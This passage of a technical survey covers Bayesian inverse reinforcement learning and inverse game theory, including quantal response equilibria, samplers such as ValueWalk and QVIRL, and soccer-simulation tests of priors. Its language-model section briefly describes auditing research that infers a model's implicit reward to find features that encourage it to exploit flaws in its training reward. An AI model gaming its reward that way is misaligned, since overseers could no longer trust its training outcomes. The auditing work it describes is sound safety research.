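So far the observer has known η. But the QRE, like a single expert's Boltzmann choices, depends only on the product of η and the payoffs. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) points out that multiplying all of a player's payoffs by ten changes the QRE, even though in standard utility theory it leaves the player's preferences unchanged. The model therefore makes sense only if people play differently when the stakes are higher.

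One solution is to measure the coefficient η in games with known payoffs. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (2021) reports that a coefficient of 1.05 best fit people's choices in a set of 2×2 laboratory games. It then inverts the QRE formula to estimate one unknown payoff from the remaining payoffs and the opponent's observed frequencies. This works if the same coefficient applies in the calibration games and the new game, and if payoffs are in the same units in both.

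Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate the payoffs and the rationality coefficient from the same play. They write the noise as a temperature τ = 1/η, so that the equations become

Xθ = τy

with y now containing only the logarithms. If θ and τ solve these equations, so do 10θ and 10τ. To choose between them, the observer has to know the length of θ, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Virk and colleagues prove that θ and τ are then unique if and only if X has full column rank and the players do not choose all their actions equally often.

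The observer first solves Xθ = y by least squares, which gives θ/τ, and then rescales the solution to the known length C. The scaling factor is the estimate of τ. In the 2×2 game with b = c = 0, the first step gives 1.44 and 0.04, a vector of length 1.44. If C is 1, the estimated payoffs are 1.00 and 0.03, and η is 1.44. If C is 5, they are 5.00 and 0.13, and η is 0.29. The play determines only the ratio of the payoffs, so the estimates of their scale and of the players' rationality depend on the assumed length.

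Virk and colleagues tested this in games with ten actions per player, five unknown weights of total length 1 and a true temperature of 2. With 10,000 rounds of play, the average errors in θ were:

| Information about scale | Error in θ |
|---|---|
| true length of θ | 0.124 |
| true temperature, 2 | 0.140 |
| wrong temperature, 1 | 0.503 |
| wrong temperature, 4 | 1.045 |

Virk and colleagues conclude that their method does as well as one given the true temperature, without needing it. But their method is given the true length of θ, which is just as informative about scale. The errors in the last two rows are also about what arithmetic alone would give. Assuming half the true temperature halves the estimate, which puts a vector of length 1 off by 0.5, and assuming double the temperature puts it off by 1. Assuming a wrong length would cause the same kind of error. In a separate test, they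 varied the assumed length from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The estimated temperature changed in proportion, while the direction of θ, and so the relative importance of the features, stayed accurate.

The extension to stochastic games requires knowing in advance the length of the weight vector behind the Q-values. This assumption is harder to justify, because an observer who knows roughly how large the rewards are may have no idea how large the discounted totals will be under noisy play. Given that length, the method did well in simulated games with eight states and five actions per player. Estimating the transition probabilities from the same record barely changed the error in the inferred rewards.

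### Suboptimal play without a model of mistakes

Wang and Klabjan had already dropped the assumption of optimal play in 2018, without modelling the players' mistakes. For a candidate reward function, let f* and g* be the equilibrium strategies and v(f, g) the value to player 1 when the players use f and g. By the definition of equilibrium, the observed strategies f_E and g_E satisfy

v(f*, g_E) ≥ v(f*, g*) ≥ v(f_E, g*)

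The performance gap is the total amount that the players lose by playing their own strategies against an equilibrium opponent. Wang and Klabjan look for the reward function that minimizes the average gap. Their algorithm alternates between training neural networks to find an equilibrium for the current reward and adjusting the reward, itself a neural network, to reduce the gap.

They tried it on a chasing game in which two predators pursue two prey on a 5 × 5 grid. One player controls both predators and the other controls both prey, so the game has 390,625 states and 25 actions per player. They estimate that Lin and colleagues' quadratic program would need about 400,000 variables and 20 million constraints for this game. The simulated experts followed an approximate equilibrium, except that each animal had a 10% chance of making a wrong move. The algorithm used 32,000 ten-step trajectories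 to find a reward function that correlated strongly with the true one, and strategies that performed almost as well as the equilibrium under the true reward.

The performance gap is less useful when equilibrium strategies mix. Against an opponent's equilibrium strategy, every action that a player uses at equilibrium earns the same amount, so using those actions in the wrong proportions doesn't lower the player's payoff. In matching pennies, a player who flips a fair coin earns zero on average against any strategy. Two players who always showed heads would therefore have a performance gap of zero and fit the game perfectly by that measure, although one of them would lose a penny every round. Freihaut and Ramponi instead use the Nash imitation gap, the most that either player could gain by changing strategy alone. Here it is two pennies, because the loser could switch to tails and win a penny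 each round instead of losing one.

The all-zero reward also has a performance gap of zero, so Wang and Klabjan add a regularisation term to exclude it. They base this term on the assumption that the reward is related to the distances between predators and prey, an idea they adapt from one of Lin and colleagues' priors. They acknowledge that different regularisation terms reflect different prior knowledge about the game.

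### Prior beliefs in the identification conditions

In Bayesian terms, the conditions for inverting a QRE can also be seen as a prior. Assuming linear features assigns zero prior probability to every payoff matrix that the features cannot express. In the 2×2 example, the assumption that b and c are zero selected the first game in the table.

The norm bound works in a similar way. With one weight for each payoff, the sums of squares of the three games are about 2.1, 87 and 0.9. A bound of M = 4, which Liao and colleagues use in one of their experiments, keeps the first and third games and excludes the second. A bound of 100 keeps all three. If the observer needs a single answer, Liao and colleagues suggest the solution with the smallest norm. For an observer who knows the strategies exactly, this is the MAP estimate under a zero-mean Gaussian prior with equal variances.

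That prior is less harmful here than in the minimax program, because the noisy choices rule out the all-zero game and the estimate is the third game in the table. But with a variance of 1 for each payoff, the prior density of the third game is only 1.8 times that of the first. Reporting only the third game would hide the first, which is almost as plausible and in which perfect players would almost never choose row 1.

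The identification conditions are still useful despite this reply. An observer may have good reasons for choosing the features, such as knowing the rules of the game. Enough data will then outweigh any prior with positive density around the true weights, provided the rank condition holds. If it fails, a Bayesian knows which differences between games will always depend on the prior.

The QRE can also serve as a likelihood. For a candidate payoff matrix A, the observer computes the QRE and multiplies the probabilities of the actions that the players took:

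P(D | A) = Π_t p_{i_t}(A) q_{j_t}(A)

where i_t and j_t are the actions in round t. This gives matching pennies a positive likelihood even if heads comes up 54 times in a hundred. It also copes with small samples better than the inverted equations do. An action with a probability of 0.05 has a 60% chance of never appearing in ten rounds. Its observed frequency is then zero, and the equations contain the logarithm of zero. The likelihood remains finite and simply favours games in which the action is rare. The price is that the observer has to compute a QRE for every candidate, which the inversion avoids.

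### A posterior with a QRE likelihood

In an early Bayesian use of the QRE, *Long-term causal effects of economic mechanisms on agent incentives* (2014) builds a prior over agents' strategies under different economic rules. It uses Gibbs sampling, which updates one group of unknowns at a time. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) combine a prior over rewards with a QRE likelihood in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*.

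They study games in which a player may care about the others. Player i has an intrinsic reward r_i, which depends on the state and the player's own action, and an altruism level λ_i. In a group of n players, the reward that player i acts on is

R_i = r_i + (λ_i/(n − 1)) Σ_{k≠i} r_k

If two players both have altruism levels of −1, their rewards are r_1 − r_2 and r_2 − r_1, so the game is zero-sum. The reward is a sum of one term for each player's action, which is Freihaut and Ramponi's separable case. A one-shot game of matching pennies does not fit the model directly, because its payoff depends on how the two actions combine. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest putting such interactions into the state.

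The direct method uses Gaussian priors for the intrinsic rewards, a uniform prior for altruism and an exponential prior for the rationality coefficient. It samples from the posterior with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which moves towards more probable rewards while adding random noise to each step. The likelihood averages over the unknown rationality coefficient, but the printed formula takes a separate average for every observed step, which describes players whose rationality changes at random from move to move. For players with one fixed but unknown coefficient, the formula should average the likelihood of the whole record.

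Villin and Dimitrakakis also show that an observer can learn more by watching the same players in different groups. If each player appears in two groups that differ enough in how the other players' behaviour affects the transitions, the QREs determine the altruism levels exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. In the 2×2 game, for example, watching player 1 against a coin tosser adds a third equation, for 0.5(a − c) + 0.5(b − d), and the three equations determine all four payoffs up to a constant.

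Finding a QRE for every candidate reward takes a lot of computation, so they propose a second method that first infers the players' policies from their actions and then favours rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal, much as Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf did for a single agent. The best version measures how far each player's policy is from a Boltzmann response to the others' policies. This requires evaluating the current policies only once, without searching for an equilibrium.

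They compared the methods on random three-player games with 512 states and five actions per player, using 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps. On a scale where random guessing has an expected error of 1, the errors in the altruism levels were:

| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| QRE likelihood | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| policies first | 0.024 | 0.352 |

The second method did better than the QRE likelihood with several groups but much worse with one. Two earlier non-Bayesian methods, which used only one group but were given the true rationality coefficient, had errors of 0.86 and 3.31.

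In four-player games, the QRE likelihood gave worse results as the number of trajectories increased. The simulated players were following a QRE, so more data should have helped. Villin and Dimitrakakis suspect that fitting the equilibria becomes harder with larger datasets. For their last experiment, a cooking game with 3,420 states in which two chefs work at a time, they left out the QRE likelihood because it would have taken too much computation.

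## Whether the full posterior can be computed for large problems

The problem that kept Villin and Dimitrakakis from using the QRE likelihood in their cooking game also arises, in milder form, when observing a single agent. Under the Boltzmann model, computing the likelihood for each candidate reward function requires solving a planning problem to find Q*. PolicyWalk reduces this work, but it still has to plan exactly, state by state. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) note that when planning requires a neural network, training it for a single reward function can easily take hours. A sampler would have to do this thousands of times.

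### Ways around the planning problem

In *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, How and Michini (2012) reduce the computation by focusing the inference on states similar to those the expert visited. They argue that demonstrations covering a small part of a large state space provide little information about the rest. In their tests, this method converged substantially faster than the original and found solutions of the same quality. However, it still requires planning for each candidate reward function.

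Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, do without Q* altogether. They assume that the observer has already watched experts at several training tasks whose reward functions are known, for instance because doctors wrote down the aims of a treatment. The observer estimates the likelihood from those records:

p̂(s, a | R) = Σ_j K_j(s, a) w_j(R) / Σ_j w_j(R)

The sums run over the recorded steps j. K_j is large if the step resembles taking action a in state s, and w_j is large if the reward function behind the step is close to R. Suppose experts went left 86% of the time when only the left had a reward, and 14% of the time when only the right did. For a reward function halfway between these two, the formula gives a 50% chance of going left, without any planning.

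Mandyam and colleagues prove that as the training records and new demonstrations both grow without limit, the posterior concentrates on reward functions that predict the same behaviour as the true one. The proof requires the training rewards to cover the range of possible rewards. Their smallest test, with four states and two training tasks, is far from meeting this requirement. The true reward is 1 in the last state, while one training task has a reward of 1 in the first state and the other has a reward of 1 in the second. With the Gaussian kernel and Euclidean distance that they use, a likelihood built on those two tasks depends only on the difference between a candidate's first two rewards, so it cannot distinguish the true reward function from the all-zero one. They report a posterior concentrated near the truth in all four states, but such a likelihood cannot produce that concentration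 in the last two.

The method also had difficulty estimating 25 separate rewards on a 5 × 5 grid. The posterior mean was highest in the correct corner but wrong in some other states. For larger problems, Mandyam and colleagues describe the reward with a few features. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 measurements and the treatment into three features.

### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

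*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents ValueWalk, a sampler that avoids planning by computing rewards from Q-values rather than Q-values from rewards. It takes a random walk through lists of Q-values. For each proposed list, the Boltzmann formula gives the likelihood directly, and the Bellman equation gives the reward function to which the prior applies.

In the cat's house, suppose the current Q-values are 9 for crossing from the hall, 8.1 for staying there, 10 for staying in the kitchen and 9.1 for leaving it. The walk proposes to raise the value of staying in the kitchen to 10.5. The reward for staying in the kitchen becomes 10.5 − 0.9 × 10.5 = 1.05, and the reward for crossing from the hall becomes 9 − 0.9 × 10.5 = −0.45. The other two rewards do not change. The sampler can then compare the new rewards with the prior and the new Q-values with the cat's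 behaviour.

Because the prior is a density over rewards and the walk is over Q-values, the sampler needs a correction for the change of variables:

p(Q) = p_R((I − γP̄)Q) × det(I − γP̄)

P̄ contains the probabilities of moving from one state-action pair to the next under the policy that is optimal for Q. The paper reports that leaving out the determinant made no significant difference in practice, but it could in other problems. For the cat, the determinant is 0.1 if the optimal policy is to cross from the hall and stay in the kitchen, but 0.01 if it is always to stay. Leaving it out would increase the probability of the second policy relative to the first by a factor of ten.

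Because the steps involve no planning, the sampler can also compute the slope of the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the slope to propose distant points that are still plausible, instead of taking small random steps. The table gives the seconds needed for each effective sample, which is equivalent to one independent draw from the posterior.

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
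|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, HMC alone makes PolicyWalk about 13 times faster, and working with Q-values gives a further 24-fold speedup. In the nine-state problem, the posteriors from PolicyWalk and ValueWalk did not differ significantly.

ValueWalk also works with continuous states, using a neural network to represent the Q-values. On three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, it took 2 to 19 hours. Chan and van der Schaar's method took one to five minutes but needed more demonstrations to match the expert's performance.

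### One Q-function for many rewards

Chan and van der Schaar use variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The observer chooses a family of simple distributions and looks for the member q closest to the posterior. This is equivalent to maximising the evidence lower bound:

E_q[log p(D | R)] − KL(q(R) ‖ p(R))

The first term favours reward functions that explain the behaviour. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. In Chan and van der Schaar's method, Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL), a neural network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian for each reward.

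The first term still requires Q* for every reward function that q considers possible. AVRIL replaces all of these with one Q-function, Q_θ, represented by a second network. It maximises the sum, over the recorded steps, of

log π_θ(a | s) − KL(q(R(s, a)) ‖ p(R(s, a))) + λ log q(Q_θ(s, a) − γQ_θ(s′, a′))

Here π_θ is the Boltzmann policy for Q_θ, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The last term links the two networks by requiring q to give high density to the reward that Q_θ implies, and λ sets how strongly. Chan and van der Schaar call this joint optimisation "theoretically suspect", because a Q-function belongs to a single reward function, not a distribution over reward functions.

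The gain in speed made it possible to apply the method to intensive-care records, where the learned policy predicted doctors' decisions about ventilation and antibiotics at least as well as the alternative methods did. The inferred reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell, which makes medical sense.

The shortcut also makes AVRIL overconfident. One Q-function implies exactly one reward for each step, so the last term pushes q to concentrate on that reward, and only the KL term counteracts this. If the prior variance is 1 and the implied reward equals the prior mean, the two terms balance at a variance of 1 − λ, and q collapses to a point at λ = 1. Because the observer chooses λ, this variance doesn't reflect how much the demonstrations reveal about the reward.

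Bajgar and colleagues gave a version of AVRIL the transition probabilities and found that its results on a 3 × 3 grid were sensitive to λ. With λ = 0.2, the standard deviation fell below 0.2 for five of the nine rewards, where samples from the true posterior gave standard deviations between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, nearly all the standard deviations were close to zero, and with λ = 0.1 the result was essentially the prior.

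### A Gaussian over Q-values

Bajgar and colleagues' own method, Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), published in August 2026, keeps the speed of variational inference but puts the distribution on the Q-values. A network takes a state and an action and returns a mean, a standard deviation σ and an embedding e, which is a short list of numbers. The covariance of two Q-values is

Cov(Q*(s, a), Q*(s′, a′)) = σ(s, a) σ(s′, a′) k(e(s, a), e(s′, a′))

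where k is close to 1 for similar embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. The network can therefore learn which Q-values rise and fall together. This matters because adding 5 to every Q-value leaves the expert's choices unchanged. The demonstrations may pin down the differences between actions while revealing almost nothing about the overall level, and independent Gaussians could not represent that.

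To get from Q-values to rewards, QVIRL subtracts the discounted value of the next state, which is the maximum of several Q-values. The maximum of Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961, which replaces it with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. For two actions, the mean is

μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν), with ν = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω

where ω is the standard deviation of the difference between the two Q-values, and Φ and φ are the cumulative normal distribution and its density. If there are more actions, the method takes the maximum of the first two, treats it as Gaussian, compares it with the third, and so on.

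Suppose the observer's estimates for the cat in the kitchen are 10 for staying and 9.1 for leaving, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The approximation gives the kitchen a value of 10.22, with a standard deviation of 0.86. The value is above 10 because the cat would leave if leaving turned out to be better. Bajgar and colleagues also tested a simpler option, which uses the Q-value with the highest mean, here 10. In this example, it would overestimate the reward for the step into the kitchen by 0.9 × 0.22, or 0.20, but they found that it works well in most cases and suggest starting with it.

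Once the maximum is Gaussian, the reward is too, because it is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables. QVIRL can then use a formula to compute the reward distribution's KL divergence from a Gaussian prior.

The likelihood needs another approximation, because the average of the Boltzmann formula over a Gaussian has no known closed form. QVIRL uses

p(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ_a′ exp(−β(μ_a − μ_a′) / √(1 + 3β²v_aa′/π²))

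where v_aa′ is the variance of the difference between the two Q-values. Uncertainty pulls the probabilities towards an even split. With β = 2 and a known gap of 0.9, the cat stays in the kitchen with probability 0.86. With the uncertain estimates above, the probability is 0.73.

The network's parameters θ then minimise

−Σ log p(a | s; θ) + KL(q_θ(R) ‖ p(R))

QVIRL's objective resembles the negative evidence lower bound, but the bound averages the log-probability of the record over q, while QVIRL averages the probability of each action separately and then takes the logarithm. QVIRL therefore models an expert whose Q-values change at random from one step to the next. Villin and Dimitrakakis's likelihood, as printed, has the same problem.

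As a result, QVIRL may remain uncertain when it should not. A gap of exactly 0.9 and a gap of 1.34 with a standard deviation of 1 both predict that the cat will stay with probability 0.86. The first term of the objective cannot distinguish them, however many choices the observer sees, so the result depends on the prior. The exact posterior would narrow to a gap of 0.9. The difference is probably small with only a few demonstrations.

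In continuous problems, QVIRL estimates the KL term from a sample of states, ideally including some that the expert never visited. Bayes' rule then no longer determines the term's weight λ, so the amount of uncertainty again depends partly on how λ is tuned.

### Testing QVIRL

Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds, each with five demonstrations of at most five steps. They treated 5,000 samples from ValueWalk as the true posterior and chose the λ that made AVRIL best match this reference on ten other gridworlds. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal policy scores 100.

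| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Return of the apprentice policy | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

The intervals show that AVRIL is overconfident, but they are weak evidence that QVIRL has learned much. The true rewards were drawn from the same Gaussian that served as the prior, so an observer who ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior's 90% intervals would also be right 90% of the time. The demonstrations also revealed little about individual rewards. The log-density of the true reward was −2.43 for ValueWalk and −2.44 for QVIRL. If these are averages per state and the prior's standard deviation is 3, the prior alone would score about −2.52.

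The last two rows are more convincing. QVIRL's posterior was much closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's was. QVIRL's policy lost only about five points, while AVRIL's did worse than random moves.

Larger problems have no reference posterior, so the comparisons mostly measure the apprentice's performance. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, and Highway, where it drives among other cars, QVIRL reached roughly the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than the other methods, and its performance varied less between runs. The other methods reached that level with 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in Highway.

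Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on the screen images of two Atari games, with 20 demonstrations of each. The strongest competing method was IQ-Learn, which learns a single Q-function and gives no posterior. Behaviour cloning learns to predict the expert's actions.

| Method | Pong | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | 701 ± 42 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | 740 ± 31 |
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | 597 ± 48 |
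| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | 658 ± 34 |

QVIRL matched IQ-Learn within the margin of error. Training QVIRL on one GPU took about 90 minutes for Pong and seven hours for Space Invaders, so an approximate posterior can now be computed for problems of this size.

It is harder to tell whether that posterior is any good. QVIRL gave the expert's held-out actions in Pong a log-likelihood of −2.09, far better than IQ-Learn's −12.43. But if these are averages per action, guessing uniformly among the game's six actions would score −1.79, better than either method. The prior also required a lot of design. It compares image patches, motion between frames and the overall screen layout, with weights that Bajgar and colleagues set by hand for each game.

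### Policies that avoid the unknown

Ramachandran and Amir showed that an apprentice needs only the posterior mean to maximize expected return. The rest of the posterior becomes useful if the apprentice should also avoid very bad outcomes.

Bajgar and colleagues give the example of a small grid in which the observer knows every reward except one. The expert's single demonstration avoids the unknown square but would be reasonable whether or not that square is dangerous. An apprentice starting in the bottom right corner can cut through the square or go around it. With the mean reward, the shortcut has a Q-value of 8.0, against 5.2 for the detour. If the apprentice subtracts two standard deviations from each reward, the shortcut's value falls to 2.7 and the detour becomes the better choice. With one standard deviation, the shortcut would still be slightly better, so the decision depends on how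 cautious the designer wants the apprentice to be.

The measure of caution in the 100 gridworlds was the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average return in the worst 10% of cases under ValueWalk's posterior. The policies compared maximised either the mean return or the CVaR under each method's own posterior.

| Method and objective | True reward | Posterior average | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
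| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

With ValueWalk, caution raised the worst-case return by about two points and lowered the posterior average by about four. With QVIRL, it lowered the average by almost 17 points and raised the worst-case return by 0.7, well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL represents the tails of the posterior less accurately than the mean. AVRIL gained the most from caution, but even its cautious policy was far worse than the ordinary policies of the other two methods.

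The policy that is optimal for the true reward scored only 64.0 on average under the posterior and −4.1 in the worst cases. It crosses squares that are safe under the true reward but that the demonstrations never covered. An apprentice that can't tell whether those squares are safe does better to stay near the expert's path, and planning for the posterior mean already achieves much of this.

### Choosing which demonstrations to request

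A posterior can also guide active IRL, where the observer picks a state and the expert demonstrates what to do from there. Rules for choosing the state usually need a measure of uncertainty about Q-values or policies, which AVRIL does not provide.

Active learning can easily target the wrong kind of uncertainty. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a grid with a "jail", a state that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses at random. An earlier rule selects demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, so it keeps selecting the jail indefinitely and the learner learns nothing.

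Another earlier rule selects the state where the expert's action probabilities are most uncertain. Suppose that in one state the first action is worth either 5 or 7 and the second is worth 1. The observer already knows that the first action is better, but not how reliably the expert will choose it. In another state, each action is worth 2 with probability 0.1 and 3 otherwise, so either could be better. With β = 2, the rule assigns 1 bit of uncertainty to the first state and 0.86 bits to the second, so the observer asks about the first.

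The method in the 2025 paper instead chooses the demonstration with the highest expected information gain (EIG), which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about a chosen quantity. Reward-EIG measures this reduction for the reward function itself, while PAC-EIG measures it for the apprentice's mistakes. For every state and action, PAC-EIG considers whether the apprentice's choice is at least as good as that action, slightly worse or substantially worse. Learning the exact reward of a square that the apprentice already knows to avoid does not increase PAC-EIG.

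PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The aim is a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ under the posterior. The paper proves that PAC-EIG gets there after an expected number of demonstrations of at most

4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

where h is an upper limit on the initial uncertainty about the apprentice's mistakes. The argument is that as long as the policy falls short, there is some state where the apprentice may be making a serious mistake, and watching the expert there yields at least a minimum amount of information. The initial uncertainty is finite, so this cannot go on forever.

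The theorem for PAC-EIG is the first such guarantee for experts who make mistakes, but its bound is more than a trillion demonstrations for 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1. In an experiment on a 10 × 10 grid, a version of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the apprentice is likely to visit met the same standard for ε and δ within 50 queries, each showing a single action. Plain PAC-EIG, to which the theorem applies, did about as well as Reward-EIG and an earlier rule based on the risk of a large loss.

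Bajgar and colleagues later combined Reward-EIG with QVIRL. In gridworlds, QVIRL learned almost as quickly as ValueWalk over 30 queries, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten. In Lunar Lander, choosing the queries with QVIRL's posterior worked substantially better than choosing them at random. This benefit is clearer than that of the risk-averse policies, but it requires that the expert can be put in whatever situation the observer selects.

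### Posteriors for language models

The expert can also be a language model. Its state is the prompt and the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and adding the token to the text gives the next state. The transitions are therefore known and deterministic, but there are far too many possible texts for exact planning.

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) brought AVRIL to this setting. *X-KD* (Cai and Yuan, 2026) uses it for distillation, in which a small student model learns from a large teacher. Cai and Yuan treat the teacher's text as demonstrations and add AVRIL's two reward terms to the usual loss for imitating the teacher, so the student must choose tokens consistent with an inferred reward function. In their tests, this improved on two existing distillation methods in summarisation,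 translation and arithmetic.

Cai and Yuan observe that the reward does not appear in AVRIL's likelihood term and influences the policy only through the consistency term. Their method keeps this structure, with a single Q-function and a weight λ. The improvement in the student models shows that the extra terms help with training, but a student can improve even if the reward posterior is much too narrow.

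Auditing a model requires a more trustworthy posterior, because the inferred reward is what auditors examine. *IR$^3$* (2026) notes that IRL has seen limited use for auditing language models trained on human feedback. The paper reconstructs such a model's implicit objective as a separate reward network, which auditors can then search for features that encourage the model to exploit flaws in its training reward.

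*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a posterior over the weights of a reward function from pairs of outputs, one of which the expert prefers. It uses the Bradley–Terry model:

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = exp(r(o⁺)) / (exp(r(o⁺)) + exp(r(o⁻)))

Each comparison is a Boltzmann choice between two outputs. The choice has no later consequences, so the observer only needs the outputs' rewards and never has to plan, but somebody has to supply the comparisons. After inferring the posterior, the framework checks how reliable it is and then tests whether the inferred reward is useful for training a policy.

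*The Alignment Auditor* treats the variance of the posterior as a direct measure of how many reward functions fit the behaviour. But a posterior can also be wide because there were too few comparisons. An auditor needs to distinguish these two causes, because more comparisons would help only if there were too few. A narrow posterior may also mislead, because the framework uses a tractable approximation, and AVRIL's results show that such an approximation can be narrow for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

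## The simulated soccer tests of the prior and of modelling the opponent

A prior's influence is easiest to measure in a small game whose true rewards the experimenter has chosen. Lin and colleagues tested their quadratic program for zero-sum games on a simple soccer simulation, using six priors. In a companion study, they used the same simulation to test whether the observer needs to treat the opponent as a player.

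### The game

Players A and B move on a grid with four rows and five columns. At each step, both players simultaneously choose to move one square in any of four directions, stand still or, if they have the ball, shoot. If they land on the same square, the ball changes hands with a fixed probability called the exchange rate, which is 0.6 in the games that the observer watches. A scores by carrying the ball to either of the two middle squares of the left-hand column, and B scores the same way in the right-hand column.

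Players can also score by shooting. The probability that a shot succeeds depends only on where the shooter stands. For A, the probabilities are:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

B's probabilities are the mirror image of A's. After a goal or a missed shot, both players return to their starting squares and one of them gets the ball at random. The discount factor is 0.9.

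The players' positions and possession of the ball give 20 × 20 × 2 = 800 states. With six actions per player, a reward function is a list of 28,800 numbers, one for each state and pair of actions. The observer knows that the game is zero-sum, how each pair of actions changes the state, and both players' policies, including the exact probability of each action in every state. Lin and colleagues obtained these policies by solving the game, so the probabilities contain no sampling error. The observer does not know where the goals are or how accurate the players' shots are.

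A goal is worth one point, so the expected reward for a shot equals its probability of success. The transitions between states do not reveal this probability, because play restarts the same way after a goal or a miss. But they do show where the goals are, since play restarts whenever A carries the ball to one of two particular squares. Locating the goals is therefore a weaker test of the method than finding the shot probabilities.

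Lin, Adams and Beling (2018), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, argue that a player's choices depend on how likely the player thinks a shot is to succeed, which may differ from the actual success rate. An observer could also estimate the shot probabilities by counting goals, but that would measure only the actual rate.

### Three prior means and two covariance matrices

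The quadratic program picks the permitted reward function closest to the prior mean, and the covariance matrix determines what counts as close. Lin and colleagues tried three prior means:

- The weak mean gives a player 0.8 points in every state where that player has the ball and −0.8 where the opponent has it.
- The medium mean gives a player 1 point for having the ball anywhere in the column that contains the target squares, and 0.5 points for a shot from any square. Other rewards are zero.
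- The strong mean is the same, except that the player gets the 1 point only in the two target squares.

Even the strong mean gives no hint that some shots are better than others.

The weak covariance matrix treats all 28,800 rewards as independent. The strong covariance matrix expresses two beliefs about the game: the reward for a shot depends only on where the shooter stands, and all actions other than shooting have the same reward in a given state. Rewards that should be equal under these beliefs have a correlation of 1. (Lin and colleagues add 0.0001 to each variance, because the program needs to invert the matrix.)

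When A shoots from a given square, B could be on any of 20 squares and take any of six actions, so the reward function has 120 separate entries for A's shots from that square. Suppose the prior mean is 0.5 for all of them, and the observed play implies that one entry must be at least 0.7. With the weak covariance, the program can raise that entry to 0.7 and leave the other 119 at 0.5. With the strong covariance, all 120 rise to about 0.7. Over the whole game, the strong covariance reduces the 28,800 unknowns to at most 840: 40 shot probabilities and one other reward for each of the 800 states.

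### Errors in the shot probabilities

Lin and colleagues measured the error as the square root of the average squared difference between the inferred and true shot probabilities, over both players and all 20 squares. The "prior mean alone" column gives the same error measure for an observer who ignores the play and reports the prior mean for every shot.

| Prior mean | Prior mean alone | Weak covariance | Strong covariance |
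|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.49 | 0.4535 | 0.0671 |
| Medium | 0.31 | 0.2169 | 0.0387 |
| Strong | 0.31 | 0.2058 | 0.0259 |

With the weakest prior, knowing exactly what both players do in all 800 states reduces the error by only about 7%. The observed play contains much more information than this small reduction suggests, but the observer can use it only by knowing which rewards vary together. Improving only the prior's covariance cuts the error from 0.4535 to 0.0671, while improving only the mean cuts it to 0.2058.

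Lin and colleagues conclude that the covariance influences the inferred rewards more than the mean does. This holds for the priors they tested, but it can't hold in general. If the prior mean equaled the true reward function, the program would return that function with either covariance, because the true rewards already make the play an equilibrium. The strong mean they tested leaves out the shot probabilities, while the strong covariance contains two exact facts about how they built the game.

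The experiment did not test a strong covariance that encoded a false belief. If a nearby defender made shots less likely to succeed, the strong covariance would still force A's shots from a given square to have nearly the same reward wherever B stood. An observer of real soccer would have good reason to doubt that B's position matters so little, and the experiment does not show how much such a mistake would affect the results.

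With the medium mean and strong covariance, the observer initially gives all four squares in a player's target column the same reward for having the ball. Lin and colleagues averaged the inferred rewards for each of these squares and could identify the two real target squares from the averages.

### Shots that nobody takes
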